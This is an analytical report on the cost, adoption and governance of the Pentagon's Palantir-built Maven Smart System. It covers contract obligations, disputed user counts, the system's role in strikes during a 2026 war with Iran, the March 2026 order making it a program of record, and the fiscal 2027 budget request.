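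The Army Research Laboratory, one of the Corps' partners in the deal, manages the services' $99.8 million contract of September 2024. Obligations under that contract rose from $20 million in the early Federal Compass entry to $70.7 million in Voidly's record of September 15, 2025, a month after the Marine Corps completed its deal. The Marine license probably caused much of the increase.

If the Marine Corps used this contract, the Pentagon had obligated at most about $51 million for the license by mid-September. The Corps' share would be smaller if other services also bought MSS through the contract in those months. The full price of the license could be higher if the Corps was paying in installments.

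The order under the laboratory's contract was due to end on March 31, 2026, and only $29 million remained below the contract's limit, too little for a second order of the same size. To continue on the same scale, the services would have needed a higher limit or another contract, and the Army's enterprise agreement was already open to them.

The license is also only part of the Corps's cost of adopting MSS. In the message, the Corps told units to expect heavy demand for training, which NGA and Palantir would help provide, and each expeditionary force had assigned support staff. The Corps did not disclose whether the license price included this help, but a service can pay for it separately, as the Army did in its order for Fort Knox.

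In the message, the Corps also called MSS "a Joint Program of Record", six months before Feinberg ordered that status for Palantir's platform. The Corps probably meant NGA's part of Maven, which already had that status, since it credited NGA with developing part of MSS. Marines also had to register with NGA before opening an MSS account. The division between NGA's program and CDAO's licenses was evidently not obvious to the services that used MSS.

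### Purchases by the other services

The Army's own purchases labeled as MSS are small by comparison. The January 2026 order and the Fort Knox support contract total about $3.4 million, and the larger of the two may not be for licenses, since HigherGov classes it as a commercial service. Army units can also use MSS through the combatant commands they serve under, and some may have bought licenses through the laboratory's contract or under orders with vaguer labels.

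In early 2026, the Navy made a larger purchase from Palantir, obligating $56 million under the Army agreement for an order that runs until January 29, 2027, according to Voidly. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-N0018926FZ079* describes the order as "Operational Level - Palantir Licenses". In military usage, the operational level is the planning and direction of campaigns, which MSS supports, so the order may well include MSS. But the description doesn't name a product, and the Navy also uses other Palantir software, so the $56 million can't be counted as spending on Maven.

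## Why demand grew: users, exercises and the war with Iran

Pentagon officials put the number of Maven users at about 20,000 in May 2025 and at more than 100,000 in September 2026. They link the latest growth to Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Demand was already rising before the war. The Army raised the ceiling of the main MSS contract nine months before the war began, and CDAO placed its $252.5 million order three months before.

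### How many people use Maven

| Date | Users | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "tens of thousands" | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer |
| May 2025 | 20,000 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of NGA |
| January 2026 | about 50,000 | James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense |
| May 2026 | more than 50,000 | Cameron Stanley, head of CDAO |
| September 2026 | more than 100,000 | Mazol |

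The first two figures conflict. Sankar gave his to the House Armed Services Committee while urging Congress to provide more money, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Whitworth said in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) that the number of active users had more than quadrupled since March 2024 and more than doubled since January 2025. By his account, Maven had fewer than 5,000 users in March 2024 and fewer than 10,000 the following January. Sankar may have counted everyone with an account, but neither figure came with a definition of "user".

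Whitworth was also speaking of "NGA Maven", which reaches its users through more than 35 tools. Breaking Defense treats NGA Maven as separate from MSS, but Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* and CSIS both attribute the 20,000 users to MSS. Some of those users may have seen Maven's detections in other software and never opened Palantir's.

The 2026 figures are no easier to reconcile. Mazol gave both of his figures in a conference speech that Harper (2026) covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, and he linked the doubling to the war. But in mid-May, after more than five weeks of intensive strikes, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that MSS had "over 50 thousand users". If both officials were right, the number of users hardly changed during the heaviest bombing and then doubled over the summer.

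Stanley also told the subcommittee of "a four-fold increase in users", which doesn't fit Mazol's January figure. He may have meant use rather than users, because he told a technology conference that use of all networks had quadrupled, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. CSIS made a higher estimate of roughly 80,000 users by assuming that the May 2025 count had doubled every six months, the growth rate Palantir claims.

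If the officials' counts are comparable, the number of users grew 2.5-fold in the eight months to January 2026 and doubled in the next eight. About 50,000 people joined in the second period, compared with 30,000 in the first, but the percentage growth rate did not rise with the war.

Not all account holders use MSS regularly. At Central Command, 13,000 people had accounts but only 2,500 logged in "at least a few times a week", according to Rear Admiral Liam Hulin, quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. The Marine Corps used a different measure, counting about 5,500 Marines who had used MSS in the month before an August 2026 training summit, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

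The number of people eligible for an account is still growing. The Pentagon's first order under the 2024 contract covered five combatant commands, and by September 2026 all of them used MSS. A new Marine Corps license that took effect on October 1, 2026, covers every command in the Corps, including the reserves, on every network its members may use. The 2025 license covered only listed organizations, on the secret network. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps, the Pentagon and Palantir did not immediately answer when asked what the new license cost.

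### The 18th Airborne Corps exercises

Supporters of MSS often cite a result from before the war. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, helped develop the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practiced every step of an attack: finding a target, checking that it was lawful to strike, ranking it against others, assigning it to a unit and firing. They began with simulations and later fired live rounds at practice targets.

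Probasco reported that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which handled targets the military had to strike quickly. Many in the military regard that cell as the most efficient in US history. It had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps used about 20.

Probasco's team studied how the Pentagon developed MSS and did not test the software. Between June 2023 and February 2024, it watched one development exercise and interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors, many of whom had built or used the system. The study gives the size of each cell but not the number of targets it handled, the time it took or its error rate, so readers can't tell what "performance" the corps had matched. Whitworth repeated the comparison in 2025, also without those numbers, and said the corps could even exceed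 the earlier cell.

The 20 people also had help. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them to use it and noting what frustrated them. The comparison counts only members of the targeting cell, so it leaves out other labor that MSS requires.

The study contains some evidence on the algorithms' accuracy but gives no accuracy rates. Soldiers noticed that the algorithms performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve them. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off because accuracy had dropped.

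Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in one hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 divided that work evenly, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco does not report that any unit had reached this goal.

The exercises also gave MSS an influential supporter in General Michael Kurilla. He championed the system as commander of the corps and later as head of Central Command, one of the first five commands to receive it under the 2024 contract.

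### The war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of Operation Epic Fury, according to military statements collected by Defense One (2026). By April 6, the 38th day, the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Pentagon officials have since repeatedly cited that total as proof of what MSS can do.

The pace of strikes was much higher on the opening day than afterward. Stanley said in a court statement, reported by C4ISRNET (2026), that US forces hit 2,000 targets in the first four days. They therefore struck about 330 a day from the second day through the fourth, and about 320 a day after that until April 6.

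The first day is weak evidence that MSS finds targets quickly. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the opening attack the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to the Indian newspaper Sentinel Assam, so planners had evidently prepared many of the targets before the war. The later pace of strikes is better evidence, because the military had to keep choosing targets and assessing damage for five weeks. But that pace also depended on how many aircraft and munitions were available and how much of Iran's air defense survived.

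Estimates of how much faster MSS made the campaign vary widely. CSIS writes that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the military could manage before MSS, but does not explain the baseline. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two claims are hard to reconcile if both refer to the number of targets, since the military fought in 2003 without MSS.

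Stanley gave two more estimates in his written testimony to the House subcommittee. He wrote that MSS and a companion system, the War Data Platform, had cut targeting "from days into seconds", and later in the testimony that the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The estimates may describe different steps, but he did not say which. Craig Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who studies war, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. He was referring to AI in general, so his judgment does not show how much MSS contributed.

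Central Command said it had used a range of AI tools. In the court statement, Stanley attributed the strikes on the first 2,000 targets partly to Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs inside MSS. The government had a reason to emphasize Grok, because it was asking the court to dismiss a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of xAI's data centers. Terrill later cited the same 2,000 targets as an example of what the military had done with Maven. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war when Breaking Defense asked what all the activity on MSS had produced (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). The public record therefore doesn't show how many of the 13,000 targets MSS helped to find and how many it only displayed or passed along.

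These numbers do not measure accuracy. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House said all 13,000 targets were legitimate, but that news organizations documented the destruction of civilian buildings. On the first day, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show the change.

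Accounts of AI's role in that strike differ. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Either way, processing an outdated record faster doesn't correct it, and a faster pace can leave people less time to notice the error. Stanley has argued that people and machines make fewer mistakes when each checks the other. To test that, outsiders would need to know how many strikes hit the wrong target and how often reviewers rejected the software's proposals.

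### Uses beyond targeting

The Pentagon now wants MSS to support much more than strikes. In September 2026, Stanley said its newer uses included logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. He had also mentioned recruitment in his court statement.

The war exposed a need for better supply planning, which was one reason for the expansion. According to Defense One, Stanley said planners had to get better at matching operations to the munitions that would be on hand over 90 days. After striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, the department also had to ask whether its supply chains could sustain such a war for months or years. Stanley wants to connect supply data all the way back to the manufacturers so that planners can prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. By his account, this work is unfinished. Harper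 reports him saying that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at understanding its "entire data architecture".

Other changes are further along. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process with a Maven application for filing situation reports, the regular updates that units send to their headquarters. CDAO and US European Command have adapted MSS to replace the command's older common operational picture, the shared map that headquarters use to track friendly and enemy forces. The National Guard Bureau, which coordinates the state-based reserve forces, has taught staff to use MSS for information ranging from weather to troop locations, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026).

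Stanley said in September that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. If the Pentagon has switched those systems off, the savings would offset part of Maven's cost. But Stanley did not name them or say what they had cost, and a headquarters can stop using a system that others still pay to maintain.

These uses greatly increase the number of potential users, because almost every headquarters files reports and tracks supplies, while only some military staff work on targeting. Stanley told Congress that the question was how to scale AI-enabled warfighting to more than three million users across the department.

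### How use becomes cost

The Pentagon pays for MSS licenses, and much of the related work, through a budget program called Mission Command Applications. The program also covers other companies' applications, the cloud computing needed to run them, and engineers who connect new data sources, according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop (2026).

The 2024 order set no limit on users at the commands it covered, so the cost of licenses rises mainly when the Pentagon extends MSS to more organizations or networks, as the Marine Corps did in October 2026. Stanley prefers licensing the software to owning it because Palantir develops it and can improve it during the license period.

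New data feeds take engineering work. During the war, CDAO's teams added sources of intercepted signals and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in less than 24 hours. They also installed MSS-linked equipment with forward units so the units could exchange data with headquarters. The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. The office has not published separate costs for this work.

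Computing may be the fastest-growing expense. Whitworth said in August 2024 that Maven had begun to slow down because the number of users was rising while its computing power remained at the 2017 level, ExecutiveGov reports. Language models have since added to the load, because using one to search thousands of reports takes far more computing than looking at a map. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that month-to-month use of MSS during the war rose 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones. Peak daily processing rose 4,425 percent, to about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The earlier peak must therefore have been around 440 million.

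Classified work makes this computing more expensive. Mazol said the department can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. The department has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program to build government-owned data centers that contractors would operate. MSS would be one of many systems to benefit, so only part of the program's cost should count toward the cost of MSS.

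The remaining expense is labor. Palantir's field engineers work with units, sometimes under separate orders like the one for Fort Knox. The Army is adding MSS to its training and education, and the Marine Corps has told commands to appoint someone to lead the system's introduction. The services pay for much of this labor through ordinary salaries, which don't appear in any Maven contract.

### A rough cost per user

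The Pentagon planned to spend more than $103 million on Mission Command Applications in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026, DefenseScoop reports. Dividing these sums by the officials' user counts gives a rough annual cost per user:

| Fiscal year | Planned spending | Users | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $103 million | 20,000 (May 2025) | $5,150 |
| 2026 | $240 million | 50,000 (January 2026) | $4,800 |
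| 2026 | $240 million | 100,000 (September 2026) | $2,400 |

The 2026 cost per user varies by a factor of two depending on which month's user count is used. It would be much higher if only regular users were counted. At Central Command, about one account holder in five logged in several times a week. If that ratio held for all 100,000 users, the cost would be about $12,500 per regular user.

The spending figures are just as uncertain. They include software from other companies, so not all of the money goes to Palantir or pays for licenses. They also leave out purchases from other budgets, such as the Marine Corps license and a $28 million NGA contract with Palantir to give more of the agency's analysts access to MSS. Whitworth disclosed that contract in 2025. Finally, the figures show planned rather than actual spending. Orders under the main MSS contract averaged about $164 million a year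 over its first two years, well above the $103 million planned for fiscal 2025, so other accounts probably paid for some of them. Using $164 million instead would raise the 2025 cost per user to $8,200.

The next user may also cost much more or less than the average. At a headquarters with an unlimited license, one more account may cost almost nothing, while the first user on a new classified network may require new computers, data connections and security approvals. The administration has requested more than $2 billion for the program in fiscal 2027. If Congress provided that much, MSS would need more than 800,000 users to keep the average at $2,400.

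## March 2026: the decision to make Maven a program of record

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. Reuters first reported the order on March 20, in a story The Business Standard republished as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. As of late November, the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed that it met the deadline, and it would not name the official in charge of the program.

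### Earlier plans

In August 2025, Feinberg first asked for a decision on the future of MSS. In a memo described in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, he placed CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Feinberg gave Michael's office 120 days to recommend who should run MSS and Advana, a data platform used across the department, and to estimate the cost of sustaining them.

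Those 120 days ended in December. In early January 2026, DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite* cited anonymous sources on a plan to create a new office. The office would take over MSS and combine it with Edge Data Mesh, another CDAO project, which moves data among units in the field. The combined product would become the program of record. A Pentagon spokesperson said there was "nothing to announce at this time."

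In March, Feinberg took a smaller step. He ordered program-of-record status for MSS alone, left the system with CDAO for the time being, and asked Michael to study whether to create a new office.

### What Feinberg ordered

Feinberg's four-page memo went to senior Pentagon officials and military commanders. It contained almost two dozen instructions to carry out by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop, which obtained a copy.

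The deadline for program-of-record status gave officials less than seven months. NGA spent nine months on requirements, documents and approvals before giving the same status to its own part of Maven in 2023. Defense Daily reported that NGA described that period as intensive and equivalent to more than two years of effort. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the MSS timeline felt "aggressive" for a program that had grown so much so quickly. Feinberg authorized Michael's office to change the schedule on his behalf if any step threatened to disrupt the delivery of MSS to its users.

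Feinberg also ordered that oversight of MSS move from NGA to CDAO within 30 days, by April 8. Michael's office and the under secretary for intelligence and security were to manage the transfer of NGA's administrative and support work to an MSS Program Office inside CDAO.

As part of this change, Michael's office was to replace NGA as the authorizing official for MSS and the commercial cloud systems it runs on. An authorizing official decides whether a system is secure enough to operate on military networks and accepts the remaining risk. Because CDAO already answered to Michael, the same part of the Pentagon would both supervise the program and approve its security. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws and asked DefenseScoop, "How do they know that the system is secure as it should be?"

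Reuters reported that the Army would handle future deals with Palantir. The Army had already signed the main MSS contracts, so this mattered less than the order in Feinberg's memo to move all MSS contracts to the Army's 2025 enterprise agreement with Palantir. CDAO had chosen to start buying MSS through that agreement in November 2025, with a $252.5 million order, and the memo now required every office buying the system to do the same.

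Military.com's *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* reports that the decision "does not replace" Palantir's earlier contracts. But if offices follow Feinberg's instruction, they will place new MSS orders under the Army agreement.

Feinberg's last major instruction concerned CJADC2, the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons. He told Michael to draw up a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan" and to assess whether the department needed a single manager for this work, DefenseScoop reported. Michael was also to consider moving MSS into "a potential CJADC2 Program Office as its permanent home," though Feinberg did not commit to creating that office. CDAO would run MSS until Feinberg's office had an approved plan.

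### The reasons he gave

Feinberg's main arguments were that program-of-record status would provide "stable funding and resourcing" for developing MSS and integrating it across the department, and that it would simplify purchasing, ensure rigorous testing and "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management." He wanted to turn MSS from "a promising initiative" into a permanent system that all the services could rely on.

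He also gave a strategic reason, writing that AI-enabled decision-making should be "the cornerstone" of the department's approach to CJADC2. This made MSS central to a project the Pentagon had pursued since 2019.

Feinberg signed the memo nine days after the war with Iran began, but the idea predated the war. He had asked for a plan the previous August, and officials were discussing program-of-record status in January. The war may have affected the timing or the choice to start with MSS alone, but the published passages of the memo don't show whether it did.

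Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status "wasn't necessary" for MSS. Every combatant command already used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). She thought the designation mattered mainly as a signal to the military services, which had not arranged formal training or enough computing power for a system without that status.

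Probasco also saw a risk in the designation. She said MSS had succeeded "because it has very little structure" and doubted that it would have grown as fast if it had become a program of record earlier. Feinberg expected the designation to make MSS easier to buy and improve, but if Probasco is right, the added procedures could slow the changes that made the system popular. Testing either view would require data on the pace of new releases after the transition, which the Pentagon does not publish.

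### NGA's program and CDAO's licenses

NGA designated its part of Maven, called NGA Maven, a program of record effective November 7, 2023. The program's director, Rachel Martin, confirmed the change at an industry conference that month, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Reports that "Maven" became a program of record in 2026 can be misleading, because NGA's part had already held that status for more than two years.

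Palantir blurred the difference between NGA Maven and MSS in a 2024 press release quoted by DefenseScoop. The company wrote that Project Maven had become "a Program of Record called Maven" at NGA, and that this program supplied the software behind CDAO's work on CJADC2, so a reader could easily conclude that MSS was already a program of record.

Military.com distinguishes the two designations but describes the second as an expansion of the first. The instructions quoted by DefenseScoop suggest a separate program for MSS instead. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, said she understood the memo's wording to mean that "nothing would change" for NGA's program, but that she intended to check. NGA referred DefenseScoop's questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer on security grounds.

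CDAO had been paying for MSS licenses since the 2022 split, as CSIS notes, so the transfer of oversight did not shift that expense to a new office. NGA had administered and supported the system and approved its security. Feinberg moved most of these duties to CDAO.

| Organization | Role before the memo | Role under the memo |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO | Paid for MSS licenses and managed text-based functions | Also administers, supports and oversees MSS through its program office |
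| NGA | Ran NGA Maven, helped administer MSS and approved its security | Gives up its MSS duties; apparently keeps NGA Maven |
| Army | Signed MSS contracts | Handles all MSS purchases through its enterprise agreement |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Supervised CDAO from August 2025 | Also approves MSS security, may adjust deadlines and plans its permanent home |
| Under secretary for intelligence and security | Held some Maven duties after the 2022 split | Helps manage the transfer from NGA |

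### What changed about the money

Feinberg can decide what the Pentagon plans to buy, but he can't appropriate money. His memo added no funds for MSS, left the contract ceilings unchanged, and gave Palantir no new order or right to future orders.

The decision changed how the Pentagon plans spending on MSS. Until then, MSS had shared the Mission Command Applications budget program with other software. DefenseScoop reported that MSS would now get its own budget line and a place in the Future Years Defense Program.

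The new status could also raise spending outside that budget line. If the services take on more training and maintenance, as Probasco expected, they will pay for much of it from their own budgets, and the dedicated MSS line will show only part of the system's cost.

The administration asked for more money for MSS in its fiscal 2027 budget request, which it sent to Congress months before the September deadline for the transition. The fiscal 2028 request, due in February 2027, will be the first after that deadline. If MSS has its own line in that request, that will be strong evidence that the Pentagon has carried out the financial part of Feinberg's order.

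### Whether the funding is "locked in"

Reuters reported that the decision "locks in long-term use" of Palantir's technology. The summary at the top of The Business Standard's version of the article went further and said program-of-record status would secure long-term funding for Palantir, which is harder to defend than the claim about use.

Congress still sets the program's funding each year and can eliminate it. The Pentagon's multi-year plan doesn't bind Congress or the Pentagon, so a future defense secretary could propose shrinking or ending the program.

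Congress can also disrupt a program by passing appropriations late, as it did to Maven in 2022, according to Demarest. A program of record can face the same problem when it needs money to expand or start new work.

A separate budget line might make MSS easier to cut, because it gives members of Congress a figure to question or reduce. When a system shares an account with other software, they may not see what it costs. Probasco told DefenseScoop that MSS was moving into areas where Congress "would want to have more oversight".

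Palantir's position as Maven's supplier is more secure than the size of the program's budget. Feinberg made Palantir's product the program of record and directed that it be bought through an agreement that covers only Palantir's software. To replace Palantir, the program office would need a new platform and a new contract, and commands would have to retrain their staff and reconnect their data.

The former senior defense official expected this dependence to grow if MSS became the main platform for CJADC2. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official told DefenseScoop. Even then, Congress could reduce the number of licenses, delay new features or refuse to pay for an expansion.

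### The transition after March

In the spring, Northern Command told DefenseScoop that it was helping to plan the transition and expected no disruption to its operations. Transportation Command also had no concerns. Most of the other combatant commands, including Central Command, which was running the war with Iran, declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon. It is therefore hard to tell whether the transfer caused problems where MSS was used most.

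DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had become CDAO's director for the program by August. She had commanded a military intelligence brigade and served with special operations forces. CDAO also listed MSS among its technology programs on its website that month. This suggests that at least some responsibility for the program had moved from NGA to CDAO, but it does not establish that all of it had.

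The larger transition was still unsettled. When DefenseScoop asked about Solsbury's appointment, a Pentagon official said the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command-and-control software. The official gave no date for completing the program of record, though the deadline was less than two months away.

On September 22, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had directed officials to do. Two senior officials discussed MSS at length at the conference he covered, but his article reports no announcement that the transition was complete. In November, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, credited the order with much of that year's growth in MSS use and investment but did not report that MSS had formally become a program of record. The Pentagon may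 have completed the paperwork without announcing it, or may have used the flexibility in Feinberg's memo to extend the schedule.

In October, the Marine Corps called MSS a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial software platform, according to Vincent, but that is not evidence that the government has acquired Palantir's code. The Marine Corps may have been referring to the data in MSS, which the Pentagon owns, or to the system as installed on military networks. A month earlier, Stanley, the head of CDAO, had said the department preferred to license commercial software rather than own it, Defense One reported.

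### Who runs the program now

The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The Pentagon said that existing programs would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley still heads the office, which remains responsible for MSS.

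Who runs MSS day to day is less clear. An anonymous source told Vincent in late November that Solsbury was no longer the program director and that several other senior positions were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm her role or name a successor. The office had also removed most of its leaders from its website, leaving only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes.

Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's chief experience officer, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." Companies, Congress and military users need to know whom to hold responsible for it. Feinberg had promised "clear lines of accountability" in March, but eight months later outsiders could identify the responsible office but not the person managing the program there.

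The Pentagon also has not announced that it created the proposed CJADC2 office, approved Michael's plan, appointed a single CJADC2 manager or moved MSS to a new office, so CDAO's successor appears to be running MSS under the temporary arrangement that Feinberg set up in March. In August, DefenseScoop still described the related command-and-control office from the January plan as an idea that Pentagon leaders had "floated". Its sources said Solsbury was working on that plan in her new job, so officials had not abandoned it.

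To create the office, the Pentagon would also have to define its job. In April 2025 *Defense Command and Control*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that CJADC2 "is not itself a system" but a way of using data to make and communicate decisions. It concluded that further progress depended on a comprehensive framework, which the Pentagon still lacked. MSS, by contrast, has users, licenses and a supplier. If the Pentagon built the new office around MSS before settling what else CJADC2 needed, Palantir's product could determine much of the office's work.

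## The fiscal 2027 budget request and Congress's response

The Pentagon released its detailed fiscal 2027 budget request on April 21, 2026, six weeks after Feinberg's memo. It asked Congress for more than $2 billion for the program that pays for MSS, over eight times what it had planned to spend on that program in fiscal 2026. The whole sum is for one year, and none of it depends on a separate reconciliation bill. As of September 3, less than a month before fiscal 2027 began, Congress had not passed the spending bill that would fund the request.

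### The plan for 2027 to 2031

MSS shares a budget program, Mission Command Applications, with related software and services. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* gives the Pentagon's figures for the program:

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million | Planned spending | |
| 2026 | More than $240 million | Planned spending | +133% |
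| 2027 | More than $2 billion | Request to Congress | +733% |
| 2028 | More than $1.9 billion | Forecast | −5% |
| 2029 | More than $1.9 billion | Forecast | 0% |
| 2030 | More than $1.9 billion | Forecast | 0% |
| 2031 | More than $1.9 billion | Forecast | 0% |

The percentages are approximate because each amount is a minimum. The plan totals at least $9.6 billion for 2027 through 2031, well short of the widely repeated $13 billion.

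Most of the program's planned growth from 2025 to 2031 comes in 2027, and the budget then stays level, so the average growth rate of 63 percent a year is misleading. The level budget suggests that the Pentagon expects to keep paying for wider access every year, as a customer does with licensed software. If it saw the 2027 increase as the cost of a one-time installation, it would presumably plan to spend much less in 2028.

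The forecasts for 2028 and later could change a great deal, and a future administration could revise them sharply in either direction. In March 2024 the Pentagon forecast a fiscal 2027 total of $199.9 million for the entire budget line that contains Mission Command Applications, according to HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*. It expected that line to shrink slightly from the year before. Two years later it requested $2.11 billion for the same line, more than ten times its forecast.

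### What the money would buy

The request covers command-and-control licenses and engineering support for the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau. It would also give the military services wider access. DefenseScoop found two large items in the budget documents:

- More than $1.5 billion would expand access to MSS across the military, as part of what the Pentagon calls the Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative.
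- $60 million would pay for the Virtual Joint Operations Center, a command center that runs in a web browser. CDAO plans to offer it to units near the fighting whose connections are too weak for cloud software such as MSS.

These rounded figures leave about $440 million for the rest of the program, nearly twice the whole program's planned budget for 2026. That money would pay for engineering, cloud computing, a system through which outside companies can develop and release applications on MSS, and work by some of those companies to fill gaps in the Pentagon's command software. Palantir would therefore not receive the full $2 billion, although it would probably receive most of the $1.5 billion for wider access to its product.

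Officials attributed the 2027 increase to the "transition of Joint C2 from rapidly deployed product to program of record". Joint C2 is the Pentagon's term for command and control shared by all the services. The new status may explain why the Pentagon wants a large, stable budget, but it doesn't explain the amount requested, because a system can become a program of record without gaining any users. The $1.5 billion item suggests a more direct cause, that the Pentagon wants to put MSS in many more headquarters.

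It is unclear how many more headquarters, users or networks the $1.5 billion would cover, so outsiders can't judge whether the price is reasonable. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more about the two initiatives, and little was public about either when the request came out. The user counts that officials have given in speeches don't help much, because they describe current use and the request is for future access.

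The Army's agreement with Palantir limits each order to $1 billion, so even the $1.5 billion expansion would take at least two orders if CDAO bought all of it under that agreement.

### The account and the budget line

The request for MSS is in the Pentagon's Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide account. It falls under line 169, "JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities", in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists every unclassified research program. JADC2 is an older name for CJADC2. The line's title doesn't mention Maven or Palantir. HigherGov lists Mission Command Applications under the line's program code, 0604122D8Z.

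The line also pays for other projects. HigherGov describes one that moves data among different systems and networks, and a series of exercises, the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which commands around the world test new software together. In fiscal 2027, Mission Command Applications would take about 95 percent of the line, leaving at most about $110 million for the other projects.

Two kinds of law fund the line. Most Pentagon programs depend on discretionary money, which Congress provides in annual appropriations. In 2025 Congress also gave the Pentagon about $150 billion in mandatory money through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation law. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, and the money in such a law doesn't need a further appropriation.

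| Line 169 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary money | $293.6 million | $2,109.9 million |
| Mandatory money | $275.0 million | None |
| Total | $568.6 million | $2,109.9 million |

The reconciliation law thus supplied nearly half of the line's money in fiscal 2026. Mission Command Applications would grow more than eightfold from 2026 to 2027, while the whole line would grow 3.7-fold. The R-1 list doesn't divide the $275 million among projects. If some of it went to Mission Command Applications on top of the planned $240 million, the program's real increase in 2027 would be smaller than it appears.

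The same code accounted for $413.2 million in fiscal 2025, split between line 169 and a second line that the Pentagon has since stopped using. The Pentagon had requested $222.9 million for that year. The larger total may help explain why orders under the main MSS contract exceeded the amount planned for Mission Command Applications. Other projects under the code could have paid for some of the licenses, though the list doesn't show whether they did.

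The request would buy licenses for a working system with research money, from a category called "management support". The Pentagon has a separate procurement budget, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense's request there has no MSS item. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) lists eight items for the office, all for other purposes, such as equipment for emergency headquarters. The research account suits a product that Palantir keeps changing while the military uses it, but using that account makes it harder to see how much of the request pays for development and how much for access.

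Line 169 makes up 44 percent of the $4.8 billion requested for management support in the Defense-Wide account. Its funding would grow by more than the category's total, while combined funding for the other programs would shrink. Members of Congress looking for savings in that part of the budget would therefore notice line 169 first.

### The request's indirect need for mandatory money

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion in mandatory money. The $350 billion assumes that Congress will pass another reconciliation bill, according to a footnote in the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the summary volume of the request. If Congress does not pass one, line 169 would not directly lose any funding.

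Funding for the computers that MSS may later run on is much less certain. The Pentagon wants $46.0 billion, all of it in mandatory funding, for AI Arsenal, its plan for government-owned data centers. Of that, $29.5 billion is in the procurement request for the Office of the Secretary, to build secure data centers and equip them with AI chips. Congress could therefore pay for MSS licenses in full and still leave the Pentagon short of the classified computing power that MSS users need for language models. The Pentagon might then have to limit use of MSS or rent more capacity, using some of the money for Mission Command Applications.

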